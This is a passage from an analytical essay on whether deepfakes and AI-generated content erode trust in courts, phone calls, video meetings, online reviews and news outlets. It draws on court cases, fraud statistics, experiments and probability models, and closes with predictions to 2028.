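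The verdict does not by itself show that jurors still trust video, because prosecutors relied on several kinds of evidence. BuzzFeed News' *A Jan. 6 Defendant Texted And Recorded His Way Through Jan. 6* describes dozens of texts in which Reffitt set out plans and actions, a video from his own helmet camera, and a recording that his son secretly made afterwards. For the deepfake theory to be true, someone would have had to forge all of these consistently. Jurors who had become quite doubtful about video could still have convicted on the other evidence.

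The case therefore shows how corroboration protects a genuine recording more than it shows that jurors trust video. Prosecutors also relied on corroboration when another January 6 defendant, Doolin, objected to an open-source video. LexisNexis' *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?* reports that the prosecutors pointed to details matching police surveillance and body-camera footage. They accepted that deepfake technology exists but argued that its existence affected how much weight jurors should give the video, not whether they should see it.

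Corroboration helps less when there is only one recording. A tenant who records her landlord threatening her in an empty hallway has no body-camera footage to compare it with, and an unsupported claim that the recording is fake could hurt her case far more than it hurt the prosecutors' case in Washington.

### A synthetic video that deceived nobody

A video of Christopher Pelkey made a criminal sentence in Arizona unfair, even though everyone in the courtroom knew that AI had made it. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Pelkey in a road rage incident in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. No jury saw the video, which Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played at the sentencing hearing. In it, an AI likeness of Pelkey forgave Horcasitas. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that Wales had written the words and openly wanted to sway the judge.

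The video identified Pelkey's likeness as an AI recreation. But the judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI", found the forgiveness it expressed "genuine" and thought that forgiveness reflected Pelkey's character. Lang then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

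On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, explains that the court accepted the video's genuine footage of Pelkey but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented words his sister had imagined as his own. Disclosing that AI had made it did not fix this. The court could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but was sure that Lang had relied on it.

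Horcasitas had not objected at the original hearing, so the appeal could succeed only if the error was fundamental, which makes the ruling fairly strong. Under the ruling, Wales can still express the same belief about her brother, and she told Gault that she was prepared to read the words aloud herself at the new hearing.

Draft Rule 901(c) would not have helped Horcasitas, because nobody passed the video off as a recording. The danger was that people would trust a synthetic video too much, even though it was honestly labeled. Listeners who hear a sister say "I think he would have forgiven you" can take her grief and hopes into account, but they can much more easily forget that the opinion is hers when a lifelike video of her brother says "I forgive you".

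### What jurors do with fakes and with doubt

Ordinary people also find it hard to set aside a video that they know is fake. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 673 participants in total, people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of those who read the warning, including people who said they believed it, still relied on the confession when they later answered questions about the person's guilt.

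Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that the task itself encouraged participants to rely on the video. People who watch a video and then answer questions about guilt may assume they are supposed to use it. A judge can give jurors a clearer instruction by telling them to disregard an exhibit, and jurors discuss the case with one another before deciding. But if the effect carries over to juries even in part, exposing a fake halfway through a trial will not fully undo its influence on jurors. That is a good reason to settle disputes about deepfakes before jurors see the evidence, as the notice requirement in draft Rule 901(c) is meant to ensure.

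Jurors may also make the opposite mistake and doubt authentic video, but few mock-jury experiments have tested this. Warnings placed above genuine political clips made viewers doubt them, and politicians' false denials sometimes do the same, but those viewers had no evidence from other witnesses and no duty to reach a verdict. *Lee v. City of Troy* is suggestive because the jury sided with the defendant after hearing the baseless claim about manufactured videos, though nobody knows whether the claim persuaded them.

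A useful experiment would show mock jurors the same trial with the same authentic video. In one group, nobody would question the video. In a second, a lawyer would suggest without evidence that it was a deepfake. In a third, the lawyer would make the same suggestion and the other side would answer it with a witness or matching footage. Comparing verdicts would show how much an unsupported accusation damages trust in the video and whether corroboration restores it. Some of the mock trials should include little other evidence, because in a case like Reffitt's the other evidence is so strong that doubts about the video could hardly change the verdict.

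Until researchers run experiments on jurors' trust in recordings, it will remain much less well documented than how judges handle them. Judges still admit recordings under the same low threshold as before, and they seldom hear claims that a recording is a deepfake. Jurors might have become more doubtful of recordings even though neither of these things has changed.

### Fakes that leave no record

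Deepfakes have caused little trouble in federal courts. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told a class there that she knew of no case in which a lawyer had knowingly tried to submit one. According to Starling Lab's account, she thinks the reason may be lawyers' duty of candour to the court. A lawyer who breaks that duty to win one lawsuit for a client can lose their career.

This works only if there is a lawyer who knows that the evidence is false. The Mendones plaintiffs had no lawyer, and their case was in a state court. State courts hear most American lawsuits, including most disputes over custody, housing and debt, in which people often represent themselves. A convincing fake voice message could decide a custody hearing in minutes. If fakes are becoming more common, they should appear first in state courts, which the survey of federal judges did not cover.

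Even in federal courts, the number of challenges is a poor guide to the number of fakes. Suppose that 12 of the two dozen or so challenges in the survey concerned actual fakes. The survey would then be consistent with 24 fakes in those judges' courtrooms over two years if opponents challenge half of all fakes, or 240 if they challenge one in 20. The committee decided to wait because of the absence of disputes, but disputes would be absent whether fakes were rare or convincing enough to go unchallenged.

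The Texas informant's false evidence shows that this risk is real. It fooled the government and led to charges against an innocent person, and the case ended without any public finding about it. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned in October 2026 that deepfakes could make it harder for American courts to establish whether audio and video are genuine.

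Even when an opponent suspects that a recording is fake, showing it can be expensive. Of the eight judges who had required something from a challenger, two had required expert evidence. In those courtrooms, a defendant who recognises that a recording is false but can't pay a forensic analyst may never get an inquiry. As the New York case shows, a party who finds an expert may still lose the argument by filing the report late.

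Draft Rule 901(c) could also hurt poorer parties who offer genuine recordings. A landlord with money could hire an analyst to raise a plausible doubt about a tenant's recording, and the tenant would then have to prove to the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. She might not be able to do that without the phone that recorded it. Judges can reduce the imbalance by letting challengers rely on an affidavit or a fact plainly inconsistent with the recording, as most judges surveyed would, and by giving the same weight to inexpensive proof from the person who made the recording.

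## Trust between people: calls, video meetings and online trade

A juror who doubts a recording can wait for the other side to test it, but a father who gets a call from what sounds like his daughter asking for money may have only a minute to decide and nobody to question the caller for him. If trust is most fragile where people judge by sound or looks alone and can't check, it should fall early on the phone. If synthetic media are lowering trust everywhere, the loss should also affect colleagues in video meetings, sellers on online marketplaces and people who have never used AI.

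### Altered faces in video meetings

Meeting software can smooth a speaker's skin, replace the room behind them or swap the speaker for an animated avatar. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,000 Americans in total, on how these tools affect trust. Each participant watched six webcam clips, about 40 seconds long, of strangers telling stories about someone they knew. Half of the stories were lies. The researchers put the clips in a Microsoft Teams window and used Teams features to make a retouched version and an avatar version of each.

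Participants in one experiment each saw only one kind of video, while those in the other each saw two original clips, two retouched ones and two avatars. After every clip, participants said whether they thought the speaker was lying and how sure they were, and rated how trustworthy the speaker seemed. The table gives trust and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting and video | Trust | Confidence | Stories believed | Correct judgements |
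|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind only: original | 0.51 | 0.56 | 59.9% | 52.3% |
| One kind only: retouched | 0.50 | 0.57 | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| One kind only: avatar | 0.49 | 0.55 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Mixed: original | 0.50 | 0.57 | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| Mixed: retouched | 0.48 | 0.56 | 57.6% | 52.2% |
| Mixed: avatar | 0.42 | 0.53 | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Avatars lowered trust by 0.03 when everyone used them and by 0.08 when only some speakers did. The drop of 0.08 is about 0.3 standard deviations, or a third of a step on the five-point question participants answered. Confidence fell only when some speakers were altered and others were not, by 0.05 for avatars and 0.02 for retouched speakers.

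Participants believed the avatars' stories about as often as other speakers' stories, and they were no better or worse at detecting the avatars' lies. As an incentive, they were offered an extra $2 for judging at least five of the six clips correctly. The bonus went to 289 people, compared with about 219 expected from random guessing.

People can trust a speaker less and still believe them just as often because, as Navajas Fernández and colleagues explain, trust is an attitude towards a person, while belief is a judgement about a claim. Participants also relied on different cues when judging avatars. Only 17% of those who had just watched an avatar said they relied on gaze, compared with 42% for an original video, and more of them relied on the speaker's tone and fluency. Faces reveal little about lying, so hiding them made participants less sure of their judgements but no less accurate.

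Given the margin of error, people may still have believed avatars up to five points less often in the mixed setting. The task may also have hidden some suspicion, because asking people whether a speaker is lying suspends their default assumption of honesty for every kind of video. In an ordinary meeting, where nobody asks, an unexpected avatar might be the first thing that makes a colleague wonder. These avatars were also obvious, a cue that viewers would not get from a deepfake that passes for the speaker's real face.

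Participants gave lower trust ratings to speakers who used the tools, but hardly lowered their ratings of speakers who changed nothing. The unaltered speakers were rated 0.50 when they appeared among avatars and 0.51 when everyone looked natural, and the margin of error rules out a fall of much more than 0.03. Their ratings are the most useful result for judging whether trust declines generally.

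### Profiles, messages and reviews written with AI

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarises a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people rated hosts on Airbnb, a site for renting short stays. When every profile was labelled as AI-written, people trusted the hosts about as much as when every profile was human-written. When only some profiles were labelled as AI-written, people trusted those hosts less. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. Labels may matter most when they help guests choose between hosts.

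*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports the same loss of trust in chats, online dating and email. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes one of the email experiments, in which people trusted an email less the more of it they thought AI had written. The emails ranged from a product question to condolences for a dead pet.

Real messages are seldom labeled as human-written or AI-written, so readers have to guess. They guess badly, often taking long-winded phrasing or grammatical mistakes as signs of AI. An honest but wordy seller can therefore lose buyers' trust when a fluent AI-written message would have kept it. Such doubt can be unfair to the seller even when it doesn't spread to other messages.

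Book reviews show what readers suspect when no researcher prompts them. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used a language model to score 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 bestsellers, for suspicion that AI had written the book. Only 4.4% expressed it clearly. The share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and about 3% for all other books combined. It was 5.7% for gardening books and 1% for books on programming languages.

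Some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean bland, much as some people called war news they disliked a "deepfake". Others had evidence, with several readers of the same book independently reporting leftover chatbot answers or an author who did not seem to exist. Dibia found such reports mainly in reviews of a few self-published books about generative AI. Books on this subject may attract suspicion because more of them are machine-written, or because the subject makes readers think of the possibility, and the reviews don't show which.

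If readers had begun to doubt every author, suspicion should be more evenly spread than this. But the reviews come from people who bought the book, so they leave out anyone who has stopped buying from unknown authors. Sales records would be a better test of whether other people's fakes hurt honest newcomers.

### Cloned voices and the fraud figures

A scammer can clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio or less, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance, which campaigns for online safety. In a "distress scam", the scammer uses the clone to pose as a relative in trouble. In other scams, the caller only has to sound like a plausible stranger. In one script from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams, the caller says "uh" and "um" while reporting unusual activity on a bank account and asking for the three digits on the back of the card.

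Listeners can mistake a computer's voice for a human one, or an imitation for the voice of someone they know. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested people's ability to avoid both mistakes and found it poor.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Cloned voices account for only part of these figures, which cover every use of AI, including chatbots that write messages for romance scams.

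The AI share is even smaller in some frauds that depend on impersonation. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* puts AI-linked losses at just over $30 million for this fraud and $19 million for romance scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives total losses of $3.05 billion and $929 million, so the AI-linked shares are about 1% and 2%. The true shares are probably higher, because victims who don't realise that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI, though some victims may mistake a human mimic for AI.

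Voice clones probably don't account for all of the recent jump in impersonation. Complaints about people posing as government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses almost doubled to $798 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, also recorded a 40% rise in such reports, but attributed it partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't require a voice. In 2024, email was the most common way for scammers to reach people who reported fraud to the FTC, ahead of phone calls.

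Rising losses are also poor evidence that trust has fallen, since a fraud succeeds only when somebody believes it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being cheated, so their losses had not yet reduced their trust.

### What people do when the phone rings

Answering a call from an unknown number takes some trust, and British habits barely changed as voice cloning spread. *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, compares the regulator's surveys of about 2,100 adults in August 2022 and early 2024. Among mobile users who check the number before answering, 57% in both years said they at least sometimes took calls from numbers they didn't recognise. The share who never did fell from 14% to 12%.

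Answers to a question about intentions moved slightly the other way, with the share who said they were "very unlikely" to answer a call from an unknown British mobile number rising from 25% to 28%. Both changes are about as large as the margin of error. Current voice clones are better than those of early 2024, and Ofcom's *Statistical release calendar 2026* (2025) lists a newer round of the survey, published in March 2026, that may show a later change.

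Even if people were clearly answering fewer calls, it would be hard to attribute the drop to AI. People who let calls ring mostly want to avoid marketing, spam and strangers, and they had those reasons long before anyone could clone a voice. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), a survey of 1,696 people by an organisation for older Americans, found that 21% of US adults answer calls from strangers at least half the time, including 25% of those under 50 and 16% of those over 50. Yet AARP also reports that older adults bore $352 million of the AI-linked losses recorded by the FBI, and ignoring strangers' calls does not protect anyone from a fraud that begins with an email or an investment advertisement.

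Phone warnings about fraud or spam sometimes flag genuine calls. Commsrisk's *10 Takeaways from Big UK Consumer Survey of Suspicious Calls and Messages* reports that half of the people in an Ofcom survey said they had ignored such a warning on a mobile call and then found that the call was genuine. Among men aged 18 to 34, 78% said this had happened to them at least once. People who obeyed every warning would not know how many genuine calls they had missed.

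The better precautions give people a second way to check. The FTC tells anyone who gets a toll demand to contact the toll agency through a number or website they already know to be real. Nationwide, a British building society, has added a feature to its app that confirms whether a call really comes from its staff, according to The Independent's *People receiving two scam calls each week on average, survey indicates* (2026). In a survey Nationwide commissioned, 28% of people were not confident that they could recognise a genuine call from their bank. Because the app lets customers verify a call without judging the caller's voice, they can trust the bank as much as before even if they no longer trust voices.

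Families can also use a password to check who is calling. The National Cybersecurity Alliance urges relatives and colleagues to agree on a safe word and ask for it whenever an urgent call comes. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, one editor describes a family code word based on a story about her father's childhood, and another exchanges digits from an authenticator app with his friends. These are anecdotes from science journalists, and neither source gives a figure for how many households have adopted the practice.

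A check between banks can protect an organisation even after an employee has been fooled. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had already flagged that account in another case, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the money. This fraud used email, but the same check would have caught one that used a cloned voice, because it did not depend on anyone recognising a fake.

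The best measure of a change in behavioural trust would be how many people who hear a relative begging for money hang up and ring that relative back. Ofcom's survey covers answering, screening and reporting calls, which are easier to ask about but are weaker evidence of trust between people who know each other.

### Trust in other people across a country

In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, a few months after the word "deepfake" appeared. The Pew Research Center asked the same question in 2023 and 2024 and again found 34%. The decline therefore came before realistic generators, and trust did not fall further as they spread. The Russian pollster VCIOM even found a long-term rise.

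These figures count against a large general decline so far, but they can't rule out a small one. Trust might have risen without synthetic media, for example as the pandemic receded, and there is no country without synthetic media in those years to compare against. Survey results can also change because the population does. If a fifth of adults die, half of whom trusted most people, and are replaced by a generation in which 30% do, the national figure falls by four points even though nobody has changed their mind.

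The question is also too broad to measure the losses that seem most likely. A woman who has reasonably stopped believing unknown callers may still think, correctly, that most people are honest.

Direct experience of AI fraud is far too rare to noticeably change the share of American adults who trust other people. The FBI received about one complaint mentioning AI for every 12,000 adults. If the true number of victims were a hundred times higher, and all of them stopped trusting other people, that share would still fall by less than one percentage point. Any larger effect would have to come from people who have only heard about such fraud. To detect it, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a local wave of scams or warnings, and compare them with people in places that had neither.

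## Predicting what happens as AI-generated content grows

Most of the surveys and experiments so far describe people for whom fakes are a small part of what they see and hear. If fakes become more common, a video that looks real will be weaker evidence, even for viewers who spot fakes as well as they do today. Suppose that 80% of genuine videos and 60% of fakes look real to a viewer. If q is the share of all videos that are fake, the chance that a real-looking video is genuine is:

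0.8 × (1 − q) / [0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q]

Suppose the viewer also checks the source of every video that looks real. The check never rejects a genuine video, and only 5% of fakes pass both tests. Replacing 0.6 with 0.05 in the formula gives the third column of the table. The last column shows how many source checks she makes for each fake she catches.

| Share of videos that are fake | Chance that a real-looking video is genuine | Chance if it also passes the source check | Checks per fake caught |
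|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% | 145 |
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 14 |
| 50% | 57% | 94% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 13% | 64% | 1.3 |

Passing the source check multiplies the odds that a video is genuine by 12, however common fakes are. When 1% of videos are fake, this adds less than one percentage point to the probability that a video is genuine, because nearly all videos already are. When half are fake, it adds 37 points. Never checking sources may therefore be sensible today but reckless in a few years. When 90% are fake, even a video that passes the check is genuine only 64% of the time, and viewers would do better to go straight to publishers they trust than to check whatever reaches them.

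The share of fakes differs from place to place. A broadcaster's website may stay near the top row while an anonymous channel in the first days of a war moves towards the bottom. Source checks may also get worse as forgers learn to beat them. Diamantis and colleagues point out that someone can point a camera that certifies its own recordings at a screen playing a deepfake, and the camera will certify the result.

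### When a careful outlet gains readers

Few people have time to check sources, so most rely on someone else to do it. The model behind the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment describes when they will turn to an outlet that checks them. Campante and colleagues assume that readers want accurate reports and that every outlet's reports contain some noise, meaning random error around the truth. Demand for an outlet falls as its noise rises. AI adds noise Δ to an ordinary outlet but only αΔ to a trustworthy one, where α ranges from 0, if the outlet catches every fake, to 1, if it catches none.

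Suppose a newspaper starts with a noise of 1 and a social media feed with a noise of 2. A reader weights each in inverse proportion to its noise, which is the best way to combine two independent reports, so the newspaper gets 67% of the weight. AI then adds 2 to the feed's noise and, with an α of 0.25, 0.5 to the newspaper's. The newspaper is now 50% noisier, so the reader has good reason to trust it less, but its weight rises to 73% because the feed's noise has doubled.

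With an α of 0.75, the newspaper's weight would instead fall to 62%. Under this weighting rule, its weight rises only if α is smaller than the newspaper's original noise divided by the feed's, which here is 0.5. That condition is harder to meet for a newspaper that was already very accurate, because even a little extra noise is a large proportional increase. Campante and colleagues likewise limit their result to outlets that are "sufficiently" trustworthy.

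In an extension of the model, outlets can spend money to lower α. More misinformation generally leads them to spend more, and the best outlets spend most. Those outlets can then raise their prices and still win readers, while less trustworthy ones have to charge less.

The reader in this model knows which outlets check their material, but real readers often don't. A reader who doesn't know, and assumes that AI has added 2 to the noise of both sources, will put the newspaper's noise at 3 and the feed's at 4, and cut the newspaper's weight to 57%. The newspaper loses some of her trust even though its checks work, because she can't see them.

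She may also cut back on news. Suppose she used to spend an hour a day on it, including 40 minutes with the newspaper. If she now spends 50 minutes, a 73% share gives the newspaper only 36. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, notes that the philosopher Sven Bernecker recommends a form of "news abstinence" as a response to fake news, which means reading less of it and avoiding some sources and topics. If many people followed that advice, it would hurt careful outlets as well as careless ones.

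The assumptions that readers care most about accuracy and that errors are random can also fail in wartime and in bitter campaigns. Readers may care more about their side being right, as many did in Sudan. And if a government pushes the same false story through a thousand accounts, a reader who compares them finds that they agree and becomes more confident in the false story.

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment fits the model, since visits rose while stated trust fell. Among readers with little previous interest in politics, visits to articles on politics and the economy rose by about 8% after the AI quiz, while visits to sports articles did not change. This also fits, because people have more reason to worry about fakes in political news than in sports. But the rise in political and economic reading was not statistically significant across all readers, and researchers who divide a sample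 into enough groups will usually find an effect in one of them by chance.

### The rising cost of checking

A low α is expensive. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises *Columbia Journalism Review* interviews with visual investigators, journalists who reconstruct events from videos and satellite pictures. Manisha Ganguly of the *Guardian* said this work once took little more than a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, but may now require costly software. The verification expert Henk van Ess described "hybrid" images that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Van Ess thinks that neither a detection program nor traditional detective work is enough alone, so a newsroom has to pay for both.

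Investigators also have less material to check a suspicious clip against. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said that far less footage is available from Iran and Gaza than from the wars in Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Some news organisations are also cutting specialist teams, and the BBC has closed its social media investigations unit.

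An increase in fakes can reduce how much genuine material reaches the public. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine clips and 10 fakes a week, and its staff spend half an hour checking each clip that looks real. At the rates used above, 806 clips look real, and checking them takes about 400 hours. If the number of fakes rises to 1,000, 1,400 clips look real, and checking them all would take 700 hours. The same staff can check only 58% of them, so about 340 genuine clips that looked real go unchecked.

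If the newsroom publishes only what it has checked, it stays as accurate as before, and readers surveyed might say they trust it just as much. But true events go unreported because it lacks the time to check them. Only rich outlets can hire more staff, so readers who move to outlets that check may end up with a few large organisations. Cheaper tools would reduce this pressure, and Abu-Fadel mentions free ones that already help smaller newsrooms.

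### Whether recordings can still keep people honest

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes two ways recordings support trust in what other people say. They can correct false statements, as when a tape showed in 1974 that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to obstruct the Watergate inquiry. They also discourage false statements, even when nobody plays them, because anyone describing a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini thinks this second effect matters more.

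Rini warns of a series of "backstop crises", public disputes over whether an important recording is genuine. Each dispute would make people more willing to doubt the next recording, whoever wins the argument. Eventually they would treat a video like a painting, trusting it only as much as they trust the person who made it. A video would then be one more piece of testimony, so it could no longer settle a dispute between witnesses, and people would have less reason to fear that a recording might expose them.

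Image-editing software did not cause such a collapse because, Rini argues, people who doubted a photograph could ask for a video. Deepfakes also make corroboration easier to fake. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said that no camera had captured this, but journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos settled the matter because nobody could have forged a matching pair so quickly. Rini told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), "We're falling down one ledge at a time." Axios suggested that people might turn to 3D video next, but Genie 4 already generates scenes that a user can move through.

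Rini warned in 2020 that within a few years people might have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers. The share of Americans who say most people can be trusted was still 34% in 2024. This is only weak evidence against the warning, because the warning was about whether strangers deserve trust. Nobody seems to have measured whether people now lie more about public events.

Don Fallis describes the loss more exactly in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), arguing that deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. Harris explains this with Fallis's example of the venomous coral snake and the harmless king snake, some species of which have similar colours. The colours reliably signal danger where only coral snakes live, but they are weaker evidence where king snakes also live. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the signal is when the danger is present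 compared with when it is absent.

The same reasoning applies to a video of a minister taking a bribe. Suppose there is a 1% chance, before any video appears, that he took the bribe. If he did, there is a 10% chance that a video will surface. If he did not, there is a 0.01% chance that someone will forge one. A viewer who sees the video should then be 91% sure that he took the bribe. If cheap generators raise the chance of a forgery to 2%, she should be only 5% sure. To get back to 91%, she would need other evidence that is 200 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

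The total number of fakes hardly matters in this calculation. The video becomes weaker evidence against the minister if even one rival has the motive and means to fake it, however many synthetic cat videos exist. The video may also be genuine, but Harris argues that the mere likelihood of fakes in an environment can stop people from gaining knowledge there. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but thinks the threat could still be negligible. Both views are possible because the threat depends on how much the chance of forgery rises, which differs greatly between videos of ministers and videos of cats.

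Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects the idea that people ever trusted recordings simply because a machine had made them. On this account, people can rely on a camera, as they can on a thermometer, because others design, use and maintain it properly, and because the people who make and publish recordings follow rules. Deepfakes make this imperfect practice somewhat worse by breaking those rules, as misleading edits and false captions also do.

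The history of photography supports this view. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by pasting the heads of real revolutionaries onto actors. American newspapers routinely altered pictures in the 1880s. According to the historian Andie Tucher, whose work Habgood-Coote draws on, this changed when news photographers came to see themselves as professionals committed to facts and used "faker" as an insult, which earned them trust without any new way to detect fakes.

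This is good evidence that trust can recover, but the recovery took decades and depended on photographers having jobs and reputations to lose, which anonymous accounts don't have. Habgood-Coote also relied on the poor quality of deepfakes, such as a 2022 video in which the Ukrainian president's head sat off-centre on his neck, but that part of the argument is now outdated because generators have improved.

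Rini's account fits the rumours about Netanyahu's death better, since people argued over each new video and no recording could settle the matter. Habgood-Coote's account fits newspapers and courts, where people with something to lose vouch for a recording. But if a recording were worth only as much as its maker's reputation, that would be unfair to people whose word others tend to doubt. Rini gives the example of phone videos of police violence against Black Americans. If viewers first ask who made the video, a bystander's recording may do little to counter an officer's word.

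### The argument that the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier concluded in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each person were overblown. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they argued that higher quality may conflict with other aims of people who spread falsehoods, such as seeming authentic. A shaky phone video can be more persuasive than a polished one. They also argued that personal targeting has little effect on most people, who don't pay attention to the messages.

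Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Six weeks before the American vote, more than half of Americans had been extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*.

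National election results, however, are too coarse to reveal small effects. If fakes swayed half a percent of voters, nobody could separate that from the effects of the economy, the candidates and the weather. The point about quality is also out of date. Generators can now imitate a shaky phone video as easily as a polished one, so a forger no longer has to choose between looking good and looking authentic.

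More importantly for trust, Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is mostly about persuasion. If a voter sees a fake, dismisses it and votes as she always does, her behaviour supports their argument. If she then dismisses a genuine video as well, her behaviour also supports Rini's view that fakes spread doubt. The 2024 elections therefore count strongly against the idea that fakes decide elections, but only weakly against Rini's view.

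The share of fakes in what people watch can grow much more slowly than the share in what exists, because people have limited time to watch and most return to the same few sources. Most people's ordinary viewing probably belongs in the top two rows of the table for now. The exceptions are moments when many people want footage of an event and little genuine footage exists, such as the first days of the strikes on Iran in March 2026.

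### When trust should hold

Four conditions should help trust survive in a domain as fakes spread: people know the source, liars face a penalty, independent evidence exists, and there is time to examine it. Each condition has exceptions, so it needs to be stated more carefully.

Known news organisations examined the same genuine bystander footage of the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023 and reached conflicting conclusions. Abu-Fadel recounts that the Associated Press later amended its investigation, CNN added an editor's note, and the *New York Times* acknowledged problems with its early coverage. A known source protects people against invented footage, but it can still misread real footage, so it also needs a habit of correcting itself in public. Trust can also hold without a known source. Viewers of the lesson about viruses had never heard of the presenter and still found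 the video highly credible, probably because it gave them little reason to suspect a lie.

A penalty deters forgers only if it outweighs the reward. In the 1920s, the *New York Evening Graphic* kept printing staged and pasted-together pictures of scandals after most of the profession had turned against faking, because sales mattered more to the paper than other journalists' contempt. A penalty also fails if forgers don't expect to be caught. The Texas informant risked a conviction for obstruction of justice and still gave the government false recordings.

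When Trump claimed that photographs of Kamala Harris's crowd were fake, there was plenty of independent evidence that the crowd was real. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures. A claim still spread that the photographs must be false because her plane did not reflect the crowd, although the plane was angled away from it. Evidence settles a dispute only for people who are willing to look at it and who do not regard everyone offering it as an opponent. Corroborating evidence must also come from sources the forger does not control, because one person can now generate several matching views of an event that never happened.

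Extra time helps people judge a video only if they can use it to gather evidence. In late 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had suffered a stroke and had not appeared in public for months, released a video address. Some opponents said it was a deepfake and that he was dead. The video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but Rini reports that the accusation contributed to an attempted coup. Viewers had days to think about the video, but this did not help because they could not visit the president or question his doctors.

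These cases suggest a stricter rule. Trust should hold where someone with a reason to doubt a recording can check it against evidence its maker doesn't control before anyone has to act on it, and where a forger expects to lose more than they could gain from the fake. A contested federal trial usually meets both conditions. A custody hearing without lawyers often doesn't, and neither does a clip that appears the night before a vote.

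### Predictions to the end of 2028

In July 2026, Pew found signs of AI on 10% of webpages. These predictions assume that the amount of AI-generated material keeps growing, so that a repeat of the study in 2028 would find a share well above 10%. If it did not, the results would not test the predictions.

Trust in named outlets is a better test than general trust in news, which also changes with politics and the mix of sources. The median trust score among the Philippine outlets in the *Digital News Report* of June 2028 should still be at least 55%, compared with about 60% in 2026. A lower score would mean that doubt had reached established outlets too, which would support the prediction of general decline.

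But Filipinos will probably not return to those outlets in large numbers. In the 2028 report, the share who get news weekly from websites and apps should still be below its 2025 level of 50%. A rise to 50% or more, with trust in social media still low, would refute this prediction and support the reallocation view.

The second *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, with about 150,000 subscribers, is a quicker test of the outlet-demand model. If the model is right, any results published by the end of 2027 should show that subscribers who received the lesson about deepfakes cancelled no more often than those who received an article on another topic. If the newspaper divided subscribers evenly into the three groups, the experiment could detect a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point. A rise in cancellations of that size would count against the model, at least for readers who already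 pay for a trusted paper.

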